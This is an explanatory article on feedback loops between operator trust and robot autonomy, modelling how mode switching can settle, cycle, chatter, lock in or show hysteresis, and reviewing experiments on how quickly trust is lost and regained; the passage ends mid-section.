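# Stability, oscillation and hysteresis in feedback loops between robot autonomy and operator trust

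## The loop between operator trust and robot autonomy

Many mobile robots can either be steered by a person from a distance (manual mode) or steer themselves using their own software (autonomous mode). One natural basis for choosing the mode from minute to minute is how much the operator trusts the robot. But that trust depends on how the robot performs when it acts alone, so the choice of mode affects the trust that guides later choices. This is a feedback loop. It can settle into a sensible division of labour, but control can also switch back and forth, or a capable robot can remain under manual control for good.

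### One turn of the loop

In an invented example, a tracked robot searches a partly collapsed office building while its operator sits in a van outside, watching a camera feed and a map. The robot steers itself until its estimate of the operator's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls below 0.55. It then hands the steering over to the operator.

The search begins in autonomous mode with trust at about 0.7. The robot crosses two rooms without trouble, then spends half a minute shuffling in front of a doorway narrowed by a fallen cabinet, and scrapes the frame. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes a similar case, in which a box missing from the robot's map narrowed an office entrance and the robot slowed drastically or got stuck. The scrape and the delay lower performance, which is how well the task goes under whoever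 has control. The operator sees the scrape and becomes less willing to leave the robot alone, so operator trust falls.

The robot cannot measure that willingness directly, so its software computes a numerical trust estimate from what the robot can observe, such as the operator's occasional ratings or how often the operator reaches for the joystick. An allocation rule then uses the estimate to select a mode. Here the rule simply compares the estimate with 0.55. The estimate drops to 0.52, so the rule selects manual mode and the operator drives.

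The operator may find the doorway just as awkward by hand and notice that the robot's planned route was sound. Trust then recovers, the estimate climbs past 0.55, and the robot gets the steering back, possibly just before the next narrow door. Alternatively, the operator may learn nothing about the robot while driving, brood on the scrape, and become less willing to let the robot try again. Both outcomes are plausible, and most of the loop's behaviour depends on which one occurs.

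*An Event-Triggered Framework for Trust-Mediated Human-Autonomy Interaction* (Williams, Chapman and Manzie, 2024) gives a more formal version of the loop. In its example, a commander supervises ten robots that search a disaster zone for ten survivors. The robots move in a ring, and the commander adjusts its radius as trust in the team changes. A tight ring detects survivors more reliably, while a wide one covers more ground. The framework has five connected parts: the robots and their controller, the commander's evaluation of performance, the commander's trust and the interventions that follow from it, an interface that carries status reports to the commander, and another that carries commands back. The interfaces matter because the operator in the van reacts to what the screen shows and when it shows it, so the scrape lowers trust only if it appears there.

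### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Operator trust is the operator's willingness to let the robot act without intervening, and it changes with experience. Reliance is the operator's behavior, either leaving the robot in charge or taking over. Trustworthiness is how well the robot can actually do the job in the conditions it faces.

Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They argue that attitudes lead to intentions and intentions to behaviour, so defining trust as an intention or a behaviour risks confusing it with workload or self-confidence, which also influence what people do. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, instead describe trust as the extent of a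 supervisor's willingness to delegate. Willingness is more useful for analysing a control loop because it is one step closer to the choice of autonomy mode, but Lee and See's warning still applies. An operator may trust the robot completely and still steer it around a corner by hand because that takes less time than setting a goal on the map, and software that counts every touch of the joystick as lost trust will misjudge that operator.

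Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the automation can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. The terms for the corresponding failures of reliance, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

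Disuse is harder to establish than misuse, because autonomy that nobody uses leaves no record of accidents or successes. Chiou and colleagues write that lack of trust led the responders at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 to drive their robots entirely by hand, although the robots had various autonomous capabilities. Whether that was disuse depends on how well the autonomy would have coped in those buildings, which driving by hand could not reveal. Experimenters can settle the question in a laboratory by fixing the robot's competence in advance. In the table-clearing experiments of *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), people with low initial trust stopped the robot from moving a wine glass. Because the robot always succeeded, every such intervention was, in hindsight, disuse.

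Misuse and disuse can also occur in one person during one session. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* examines software that marks possible undersea threats for a human to accept or reject. It measures misuse as the share of wrong cues a person accepts and disuse as the share of correct cues a person rejects, so the same person can score badly on both. Such a person's trust may be about right on average but still fail to separate good cues from bad, which Lee and See would describe as poor resolution. Trust can also vary between a robot's skills. An operator driving a ground robot remotely can trust its terrain map but distrust its path planning or choice of speed, as *Tele-Traversability* (2026) points out. Representing trust as a single number between 0 and 1 is convenient, but it omits these differences from any model of the feedback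 loop that uses it.

### Who chooses the mode

In the simplest version of the loop, which contains performance, operator trust, the operator's decision and the resulting mode, the operator chooses the mode. The software needs neither a trust estimate nor an allocation rule, because the operator's own judgement replaces both. In a real-robot experiment by Chiou and colleagues, a wheeled robot explored part of a university building and the operator could change modes with a button. Trust is only one influence on the operator's choice. From their earlier experiments, they concluded that operators tend to return to a preferred mode, and that the preference may reflect trust in the software or simply a liking for being in control.

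In the other version, the robot chooses the mode. The loop still includes performance, operator trust and mode, but a trust estimate and an allocation rule replace the operator's decision. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) credits Xu and Dudek with an early example from 2012, a robot that adapted its behaviour when trust crossed a threshold. This version lets the robot react while the operator is busy with something else, but it adds two sources of error. The estimate may be wrong or late, and the rule may be badly set even when the estimate is right.

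A robot can also respond to lost trust by changing how it drives instead of handing over control, and this still closes the loop. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, built robots that switch to more conservative control when they sense a loss of trust, with a human supervisor who takes over only occasionally.

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) gives a fuller example of a robot choosing the mode. On each trial, a simulated robot arm on a mobile base either tries to collect an object from a shelf by itself or asks the supervisor to do it by joystick. If the robot tries, the supervisor can let it go ahead or interrupt. A successful solo attempt scores 3 points, a failed one loses 4, a request for help scores 1, and an interruption scores 0. The software treats the supervisor's trust as a hidden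 state that is either high or low, keeps updating the probability that it is high, and selects actions that should maximise the score over time.

Trust matters even to a robot whose only goal is to collect points, because people with low trust interrupt more, especially on hard trials. Suppose for simplicity that the robot considers only the present trial. If the supervisor never interrupts, trying earns more on average than asking for help once the chance of success exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. If the supervisor interrupts half the time, half the attempts earn nothing, and the break-even chance of success rises to 6/7, or about 86%. An equally competent robot should therefore ask for help more often when trust is low. In the experiments, the policy that took account of trust outperformed the best policy that ignored it.

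The supervisor in that experiment could still interrupt, so both versions of the loop were running at once, with the operator acting on actual trust and the robot on an estimate of it. Such mixed arrangements can produce conflict over control. In one condition of the experiment by Chiou and colleagues, both the operator and a software switcher could change the mode. When operators left the planned path to look at a hazard sign, the switcher treated the detour as a drop in performance and selected autonomous mode, and the operators took control back. The switcher measured performance and did not estimate trust, and the conflict arose because it and the operator had different goals. This differs from a trust loop that alternates by itself, although the two might look much the same in a log of mode changes.

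The field's terminology does not help to tell the versions apart. Some researchers use "shared control" for systems in which the human adjusts the level of autonomy and "shared autonomy" for those in which the system adjusts it, but Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, find so much overlap in practice that they use the terms interchangeably. The older term "traded control" is more exact and means that human and machine take turns in control. Of the 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 in their survey, only 12 used traded control, while 32 blended the human's and the robot's inputs.

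### Negative and positive feedback

Feedback is negative when the loop counteracts a change and positive when it reinforces one; the terms don't mean bad and good. A thermostat is the usual example of negative feedback, since it turns the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms. Positive feedback occurs when passers-by choose a restaurant by how busy it looks, because each customer who goes in makes it more attractive to the next. Two restaurants with the same kitchen can then end up one full and one empty because of where the first customers happened to go.

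The search robot can behave like either, and its allocation rule alone does not determine which. Under this rule, low trust leads to manual mode. If trust then recovers while the operator drives, the loop has counteracted the fall, as a thermostat would. If trust keeps falling, the loop has reinforced the fall, as with the empty restaurant.

There is some evidence for both positive and negative feedback. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted a model to people's choices between autonomous delivery and manual control, and found that choosing manual control was associated with a further decline in trust. This fits positive feedback, but people whose trust was already falling may have been the ones who chose manual control, in which case driving by hand did not cause the decline. For negative feedback, Mangalindan and colleagues estimate that a robot's request for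 help on a hard task can raise trust. They also assumed when building the model that a request on an easy task counts as a bad experience. If that assumption is right, the sign of the feedback could change with the difficulty of the terrain, so a robot whose requests restore lost trust among rubble could reduce trust further in an empty corridor.

High trust can reinforce itself too. Lee and See note that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. They also describe how a small initial difference in trust between two operators could grow. The operator with slightly more trust engages the automation, sees it work and trusts it more, while the other stays with manual control and trusts it less.

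Reversing the allocation rule also reverses the sign of the feedback. In *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018), high trust activates manual planning. Trust here means trust that the robot can follow a tight path between obstacles. An operator who has this trust and is not overloaded draws an efficient route by hand. Otherwise, the robot plans a safer, longer route by itself. If trust rises during manual planning, this rule keeps manual planning in place, whereas the search robot's rule would end it.

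### Five kinds of behaviour

A loop with negative feedback can still oscillate. A thermostat that can only turn the heating fully on or off never holds a room at exactly one temperature, and the search robot may likewise keep trading control with the operator at regular intervals, which is called cycling. Chatter is much faster. The estimate jitters around 0.55, and the mode changes with every new sample.

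Overshoot occurs when trust or autonomy moves past the level at which the rule was designed to stop it. If the trust estimate lags, the operator's real trust may be far below 0.55 by the time control of the steering switches.

Lock-in arises from positive feedback. The current mode keeps the operator from getting the experience that would justify switching. For example, an operator who drives everywhere by hand never sees the robot improve.

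Hysteresis means that the response to a given level depends on whether that level was reached by rising or falling. Lee and See suggest that trust may behave this way, but designers also build in hysteresis deliberately by setting one threshold for entering a mode and another for leaving it. If the search robot gave up the steering when its estimate fell to 0.50 and took it back only when the estimate rose to 0.60, then at 0.55 whichever of the robot or the operator was already steering would continue.

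## When the loop settles, cycles or locks in

A model with only one changing quantity, operator trust, can produce settling, cycling, chatter and lock-in. The model is only an illustration, since its numbers do not come from an experiment and it assumes that the robot's estimate of trust is always exact and up to date. But its consequences are simple enough to work out by hand.

### Two targets and a threshold

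In each mode, trust moves toward a trust target, the level it would eventually reach if the mode and the robot's performance stayed as they are. Call the target A in autonomous mode and M in manual mode. Trust moves at a rate proportional to the distance it still has to go:

rate of change of trust = (target − trust) / time constant

With a time constant of 60 s, trust covers about 63% of the remaining distance to its target each minute. Crossing the threshold of 0.55 changes the mode and therefore the target.

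*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1999 version of the rate law by Jonker and Treur, in which trust changes in proportion to the gap between experience and present trust. Williams and colleagues fitted a related model to data from 51 people supervising a simulated search team. Their model had separate coefficients for good and poor performance, so trust could fall and recover at different speeds. The participants adjusted the size of the robots' formation but never drove the robots, so the study provides no estimate of M.

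Separate targets for the two modes also have a precedent. In *Mutual Trust Based Scheduling for (Semi)autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Shi and colleagues simulated robots whose performance falls toward a minimum in autonomous mode and rises toward a maximum in manual mode. For the first of their three robots, performance moves 17% of the remaining distance to the minimum per time step in autonomous mode and 25% of the remaining distance to the maximum in manual mode. These targets apply to performance, and trust then responds to performance.

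A mode can last only if its target lies on the side of the threshold that selects it. Autonomous mode lasts if A is above 0.55, and manual mode lasts if M is below 0.55. Each condition can hold or fail, which gives four combinations.

| | M above 0.55 | M below 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| **A above 0.55** | settles in autonomous mode | either mode can last; history decides |
| **A below 0.55** | cycling | settles in manual mode |

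Suppose A is 0.80 and M is 0.70. An operator whose trust starts at 0.40 drives at first, and trust rises toward 0.70. When it passes 0.55, the robot takes over, and trust continues up to 0.80. The mode changes only once. If A is 0.30 and M is 0.40, the reverse happens. The robot drives at first if trust starts at 0.70, but the operator soon takes over and keeps control. Either outcome may be right or wrong for the task. The model determines only where trust goes, so the loop can settle on more trust than the robot deserves.

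Biologists use the same reasoning for networks of genes that switch on and off when protein concentrations cross thresholds. *Qualitative control of periodic solutions in piecewise affine systems* (2009) gives the general form. In each region between thresholds, the concentrations move toward a "focal point". If the focal point lies inside that region, the concentrations settle there. Otherwise they cross a threshold and move toward a new focal point.

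### Cycling and chatter

In the cycling case, A is 0.30 and M is 0.80. The operator's trust falls whenever the robot drives and recovers whenever it doesn't, so neither mode can last.

How long each turn takes follows from the rate law. Because trust closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance in each unit of time, the distance shrinks exponentially. If trust starts at x and moves toward a target g, its distance from the target after a time t is (x − g) multiplied by e^(−t / time constant). Setting that equal to y − g and solving for t gives the time trust needs to travel from x to y:

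t = time constant × ln((x − g) / (y − g))

The UC San Diego lecture notes *Dynamical Systems* derive an equivalent formula for any quantity that relaxes toward a fixed level in this way. The formula applies only when y lies between x and g. Trust keeps getting closer to its target without ever reaching or passing it.

With the pair of thresholds at 0.50 and 0.60, the search robot cycles between modes. In autonomous mode, trust falls from 0.60 toward its target of 0.30 and reaches 0.50 after 60 × ln(0.30/0.20), or about 24 s. In manual mode, it rises from 0.50 toward its target of 0.80 and reaches 0.60 after about another 24 s. The full cycle takes just under 49 s and repeats as long as the targets don't change.

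The two turns last equally long only because the targets are equally far from the thresholds. If M were 0.65, trust would rise more slowly as it neared 0.60, and the operator would have to drive for 66 s, while the robot's turn would still last 24 s. If M were 0.58, trust would never reach 0.60 and the operator would keep steering permanently, although a single threshold at 0.55 would have produced switching. Cycling with two thresholds therefore requires A to be below the lower one and M to be above the upper one, which is one consideration in choosing the gap between them.

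The period also scales with the time constant, and the 60 s used here is an assumed value chosen for convenience. According to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, the trust people learn from using a system changes over hours to days, while their reactions to the immediate situation change over seconds to minutes. If the time constant were an hour, each turn would last about 24 minutes. Someone watching a half-hour trial might see one change of mode and have no reason to suspect a cycle.

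Moving the thresholds closer together shortens the period. With thresholds at 0.545 and 0.555, it falls to 4.8 s. A gap of 0.001 cuts it to about half a second, and with a single threshold and no delay it shrinks to zero. This rapid switching is called chatter. In real software, the sampling rate limits how fast the mode can switch. Near 0.55, trust moves by about 0.004 per second in either mode, so software that checks it once a second would change the mode at every check. On a plot, trust would look almost constant at 0.55 even though control of the steering changed every second.

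The rule does not give a usable mode at the threshold, where each mode immediately pushes trust into the other's region. *Qualitative control of periodic solutions in piecewise affine systems* leaves its switching function undefined there. *Dynamical Properties of a Two-gene Network with Hysteresis* (2014) instead adds hysteresis to a threshold model of two genes, which makes it possible to analyse whether solutions exist and whether they settle.

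People who choose the mode themselves don't seem to switch rapidly back and forth. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, modelled data from 24 people running a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant in four-minute trials. They could switch between automatic and manual control whenever they liked, but they usually spent a whole trial in one or the other. In the model, an operator's preference for automation is their trust in it minus their confidence in their own manual control. The operator switches to automatic control when this preference rises above a positive threshold, and back to manual when it drops below the matching negative one.

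With both thresholds at zero, the simulated operators switched modes frequently within each trial, and the model explained only 6% of the variance in one experimental condition. With thresholds at plus and minus 0.7, the operators' first choice became permanent, and the model explained 4%. With thresholds at plus and minus 0.27, it explained 79%. Gao and Lee chose their values partly by searching for a good fit, so 0.27 isn't a measured property of human operators. But the poor fits at both extremes suggest that operators have something like a hysteresis band of their own.

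Alternation can also be deliberate. Wang and colleagues switch modes to keep trust between an upper and a lower limit. The operator takes over when trust is too high and returns control to the robot when it is too low, the reverse of the search robot's rule. Over 200 time steps, trust in all three simulated robots stayed within its limits while control alternated. The result shows that the scheduling works for the chosen coefficients, but because no human operators took part, it is little evidence of whether people would tolerate it.

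### Two operators and one robot

The lock-in case reverses the targets, with A at 0.80 and M at 0.30, and uses the single threshold at 0.55. Operator trust now rises when the robot drives and falls when it doesn't.

We can now put numbers to Lee and See's example of two operators who drift apart after a small initial difference in trust. Their robots are identical, but one operator starts with trust at 0.50 and the other at 0.60, perhaps because the second saw a good demonstration that morning. The first operator starts by driving, and trust falls to 0.37 after one minute and 0.33 after two. The second lets the robot drive, and trust rises to 0.73 and then 0.77. The difference grows from 0.10 to about 0.45 in two minutes, and it will approach 0.50. If the first operator's trust had started 0.06 higher, it would have settled at the same level as the second's.

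The timing of a failure matters for the same reason. Suppose the second operator's trust falls by 0.06 when the robot scrapes a door frame. At the very start, the scrape would lower trust from 0.60 to 0.54, the operator would take over, and trust would slide toward 0.30. Two minutes later, it would lower trust from 0.77 to 0.71, and trust would soon recover. Once trust has settled at 0.30, only a sudden gain of more than 0.25 from something outside the model, such as a demonstration, would return the robot to autonomous mode.

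With the two thresholds at 0.50 and 0.60, the outcome depends on the starting mode as well as the starting trust. From a starting trust of 0.55, trust falls to 0.30 if the operator is driving at the start and rises to 0.80 if the robot is.

Positive and negative feedback play the same roles in cell biology. *Computing with biological switches and clocks* describes positive feedback as the key to switch-like behaviour and negative feedback as a requirement for oscillation.

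### What happens to trust while the robot sits unused

The cycling and lock-in examples use the same two values, 0.30 and 0.80, but assign them to opposite modes. An experimenter can estimate A by letting the robot drive and asking the operator how much they trust it. M is harder to estimate because it depends on how trust changes when the operator gets little or no new evidence about the robot's driving.

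People may drift back to what they believed before they started, as they do in Gao and Lee's model. There, belief in the automation's capability moves toward its true capability while the operator can observe the automation, and back toward its initial value when the operator can't. The initial belief then serves as M, so the direction of drift depends on the person. An operator who started with high hopes and was disappointed will regain trust while driving, which leads to cycling if the robot keeps disappointing. An operator who started out sceptical will become sceptical again, which can lead to lock-in even if the robot did well on its last outing.

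The pasteurisation data provide little evidence about whether this drift is real, because the model fitted about equally well when belief returned to its starting point in a single step and when it practically never returned. Since every trial began under automatic control, Gao and Lee treated the plant's automation as observable in both modes. The drift in their fitted model therefore affected only people's beliefs about their own manual skill.

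If an operator could judge the robot's driving equally well whether the robot or the operator was steering, A and M would be the same number. Both would then lie on the same side of the threshold, so neither cycling nor lock-in could occur.

Memory of failures may also fade. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a 2017 model by Akash and colleagues in which trust depends on current experience, a running average of past trust that discounts older values, and a fixed expectation. If current experience drops out while the robot is idle, trust moves toward a mixture of the long-run average and the expectation. A robot that worked well for an hour and then scraped a door frame will regain trust, because its average is better than its latest performance. Likewise, a robot with a poor record that got lucky in one room will lose the trust it just gained.

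Driving also changes the operator. In *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop*, a measure of workload rises toward 1 while the operator plans routes by hand and decays toward 0 otherwise, and human performance falls as workload rises. A tired operator would presumably be more willing to let the robot drive, which would raise M and favour cycling. In that model, however, a drop in human performance also lowers trust in the robot, which would favour lock-in. Both effects are possible at once, since a tired operator could trust the robot less and still want to hand over the joystick.

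Practice at manual control probably makes operators less willing to hand control to the robot. In the pasteurisation experiment, self-confidence rose substantially when people used manual control during automation faults, according to averages from six participants in one condition. An operator who has become more confident at steering through rubble may be less willing to give up control, even if their opinion of the robot has not changed.

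These influences can act at different speeds, so M may change over time. Trust might fall for the first few minutes of manual driving, as the operator dwells on the scrape, and rise later as fatigue sets in. Such a loop would look locked in for a while and then switch. Finding the sign of the feedback therefore requires measuring trust during manual control for long enough that the slower influences appear.

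### Why trust cannot overshoot in this model

In the two-threshold cycle, trust reverses direction at exactly 0.50 and 0.60. It never overshoots because its direction depends only on its current value and the current mode, so it starts moving toward the new target as soon as the mode changes.

According to the UC San Diego notes, a single quantity on a line can't oscillate if its rate of change depends only on its own value. It moves in one direction until it reaches the first stable resting point. To go past a level and come back, it would have to both rise and fall at the same value, but each value allows only one direction. The two-threshold cycle is possible because the mode acts as a memory. At 0.55, trust rises if the operator is driving and falls if the robot is, so trust alone doesn't describe the whole system.

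The result also fails if the rule changes with time. A search that alternates between clear corridors and rubble would make A rise and fall, and trust would rise and fall with it. The mode might then switch at regular intervals even though the feedback between trust and autonomy wasn't the cause.

Overshoot needs a delay or a second changing quantity. Gao and Lee's model has such a quantity, since trust follows belief and belief follows experience. Suppose that belief moves toward 0.30 in autonomous mode and 0.80 under manual control, with a time constant of 60 s, and that trust follows belief with a time constant of 20 s. The operator switches modes at a single trust threshold of 0.55. Both belief and trust start at 0.70 in autonomous mode. Trust reaches 0.55 after about 48 s, when belief is already down to 0.48. The operator takes over and belief starts to recover at once, but trust keeps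 falling for another 11 s, to 0.53, because belief is still below trust.

This is overshoot, but it doesn't produce a lasting cycle. The operator's first turn lasts 26 s, the robot's next turn 16 s and the operator's second turn 12 s, and the turns keep getting shorter as the system slowly approaches chatter. *A nested bistable module within a negative feedback loop*, a study of oscillations in cells, explains that a lasting cycle needs negative feedback that acts late enough to keep the system from settling at its resting point. The lateness can come from an explicit delay, several intermediate steps or hysteresis. A trust loop could easily have all three, since software takes time to form an estimate, operators take time to change their minds, and designers add hysteresis to prevent chatter.

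## How fast operators lose and regain trust

In the cycling example, trust rises and falls with the same time constant, 60 s. Many researchers believe that real trust falls quickly after a failure and recovers slowly. That belief combines a claim about size, that a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it, with a claim about speed, that trust takes longer to rise to a high target than to fall to a low one. The experiments support the claim about size fairly well but provide much less evidence about speed, which is what a time constant describes.

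### From pump faults to trial-by-trial ratings

The idea goes back to an experiment on a simulated pasteurisation plant that Lee and Moray published in 1992. Participants could run each of two pumps and a heater automatically or by hand. They completed 60 trials over three days, ten of them for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and dropped sharply at both faults.

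Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial as a function of trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. Because trust in this model depends partly on its previous value, it moves to a new level gradually. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) also found that the effects of faults spread over several trials.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had participants use software that diagnosed faults in a space capsule's simulated life-support system. Participants experienced about 20 successes and one or two failures of the software, and rated their trust five times. The failures had stronger effects than the successes. Manzey and colleagues explain this with "feedback loops" driven by experience, in which successes trigger a positive loop and failures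 trigger a negative one. "Positive" and "negative" here refer to good and bad experience, so their negative loop is not negative feedback in the sense that a thermostat uses it. In a related study, *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with the software before it failed and whether the failure was their first or second, and again found that failures had stronger effects than successes.

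Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, used a decision aid that failed regularly, because one or two failures can't show how people respond to such a machine. Each of their 75 participants studied 150 pictures and then, in 40 trials, tried to pick the familiar picture out of a pair. On each trial, participants answered alone, saw the aid's recommendation, answered again and learned whether their final answer was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

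When a participant's own answers were both wrong, bad advice lowered trust by 4.2 points on average and good advice raised it by 1.6. When both answers were right, the average loss was 3.7 points and the average gain 1.2. The differences between loss and gain were 0.66 and 0.62 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which are usually considered medium-sized effects. By these figures, one failure cancels the gain from about three successes, so an aid needs to be right roughly three-quarters of the time to keep trust from falling. This fits reasonably well with final trust, which averaged 57 with the 70% aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid.

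However, someone who treated successes and failures the same way could produce the same numbers. Suppose that trust stands at 75, and that each trial moves it 5.6% of the way toward 100 after a success or toward 0 after a failure. A success then adds 1.4 points and a failure removes 4.2, because 75 is three times as far from 0 as from 100. If this were the whole explanation, the steps should differ between people with high and low trust, and so between the three reliability groups. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups, but this is a weak test because the groups' trust levels diverged only gradually over 40 trials.

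Changes in trust also depended on whether the advice changed the participant's answer. When participants started with the right answer, trust fell by 5.0 points if bad advice led them to a wrong one, but by only 3.7 if they ignored it. Good advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a wrong answer and by 1.2 when the participant was already right. If the search robot's operator reacts similarly, a harmless scrape should reduce trust less than one that damages a sensor. Getting through a doorway should also raise trust more when the operator finds that doorway difficult.

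*Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* reports on a physical robot that worked with people on five batteries in a row and either always succeeded or always failed. Trust in the successful robot rose significantly overall, but between consecutive batteries it rose significantly only from the first to the second. Trust in the failing robot fell significantly at most steps. Trust in the successful robot was already fairly high after one battery, so it had limited room to grow.

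### Separate speeds for good and bad performance

Williams and colleagues estimated how fast trust changed separately from how much it changed, which makes their study the most useful for setting time constants. In their simulation, 51 participants used robots to search a 50 km square for 30 survivors. After a one-minute practice, each participant completed two full sessions and reported whenever their trust rose or fell. Each report moved their recorded trust by 5 percentage points. If 45 s passed without a report, the simulation paused until the participant gave one. Participants could also earn points by solving subtraction problems, so they had to divide their attention between the problems and the robots.

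The core of the model is one line:

next trust = A × present trust + B × performance + G

Performance is the recent rate of finding survivors minus the average rate so far. The constants A, B and G have one set of values when performance is positive and another when it is negative. This makes the model a switched system, but the switch is in how the supervisor responds, not in who is steering. Further sets of values keep trust within its scale.

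The constant A, called a pole, determines how much of trust's distance from its resting level remains after each step. Suppose trust is 20 points above that level. With A at 0.9, 18 points remain after one step and about 7 after ten. With A at 0.99, about 18 points remain after ten steps. With A at 1, trust never drifts back by itself. The time constant is −1/ln(A) steps, which is 9.5 steps for a pole of 0.9 and about 100 for a pole of 0.99. Williams and colleagues give the model's memory lengths in seconds, which implies that a step lasts one second.

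They also tried a version with two poles, which allows an extra lag. For every participant, the weaker pole was below 0.10, so at least 90% of its effect vanished within a step. The dominant pole was between 0.9 and 1. Trust therefore changed slowly, and one slow quantity described it about as well as two. This counts against overshoot in which trust lags behind belief. The 20 s lag in the earlier overshoot example would have appeared as a second pole of about 0.95.

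The method may make trust seem to change more slowly than it does, because people reported their trust only occasionally. If the reconstructed record stayed flat between reports, recorded trust would equal its previous value at most steps, and fitting the model would push A toward 1 even if people's trust changed in between. The flat stretches could also hide a short lag.

Williams and colleagues next grouped people by their pair of poles. They chose three clusters because using more produced clusters of only one person. The ambivalent cluster, with 59.2% of participants, had nearly equal poles for good and poor performance. The pessimistic cluster, with 32.6%, lost trust quickly and gained it slowly. The optimistic cluster, with about 8%, gained trust quickly and lost it slowly. These percentages match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, so the optimistic cluster probably contains only four people.

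| Cluster | Pole, poor performance | Pole, good performance | Time constant, poor performance | Time constant, good performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 0.998 | 0.997 | about 500 s | about 330 s |
| Pessimistic | 0.988 | 0.997 | about 83 s | about 330 s |
| Optimistic | 0.996 | 0.971 | about 250 s | about 34 s |

Judged by speed, the popular description fits about a third of this sample. In the ambivalent majority, though, a performance shortfall still lowered trust almost three times as much as an equal surplus raised it (the performance coefficient B is 24.2 for poor performance and 8.9 for good). The ratio of losses to gains in the picture experiment was similar.

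The pessimistic cluster is harder to interpret. A pole gives the speed at which trust approaches its resting level, but not the level itself. The cluster's performance coefficients are also negative, so in the fitted model, trust falls as performance improves within each range of performance. The label "quick to lose" is based only on the poles, so it would be rash to treat these 16 people as a well-understood type. Williams and colleagues also attribute some of their personalised models' errors to people responding differently in their two sessions.

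### Quick recovery after a single failure

The strongest evidence against slow recovery comes from an experiment with real money at stake. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 online participants videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Together, the two answers give a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

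The first video showed a success, one of five failures, or one of those failures followed by a success. Everyone then watched two more successes. The change in score after the first video depended on what went wrong:

| Failure in the first video | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the bottle with a closed gripper | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Freezes for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
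| Puts a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Puts a stapler in the trash | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Puts a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| No failure | | +1.31 |

Many viewers did not recognize some of these failures. In the thermos condition, 42% thought the robot had succeeded, even though the bottle was still on the table. The evidence that the five failures differed in their effects was weak after correction for multiple tests.

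Violette and colleagues found that when the robot failed and then succeeded within the same video, the success raised trust about as much, on average, as a success with nothing before it. The difference was not significant, but with only about 30 people per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate one. Trust rose about one point less after a closed-gripper failure followed by a success than after a success alone, and each figure had a standard error of about 0.7.

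After the two further successes, the average score in every condition was above its starting point, and 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. So two successes were enough to reverse the loss of trust from the worst single failure. A gap of 0.70 points remained between people whose first video contained only a failure and everyone else. The failure may have had a lasting effect, but these people had also seen one fewer success, which alone could explain the gap.

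Trust in automated driving recovers in a similar way. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, found that trust declined after malfunctions and requests for the driver to take over, then recovered as the car drove without errors. Telling people about the system's limitations beforehand could prevent the decline.

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people in a laboratory solved six puzzles with a physical robot that failed in the second, fourth and sixth. Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 6.66 to 5.69 after the first failure, but the number of failures had no significant effect after that. Trust may have recovered during the error-free third and fifth puzzles, or people may have come to expect the failures. Participants didn't rate their trust after those two puzzles, so the ratings can't distinguish these explanations.

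### Little recovery after a long bad spell

Trust behaves differently when a machine has been unreliable for a long time. The main evidence is a 2024 experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, which *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) later extended. Rittenberg's team had 98 people judge whether images contained more blue or more orange, with advice from an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

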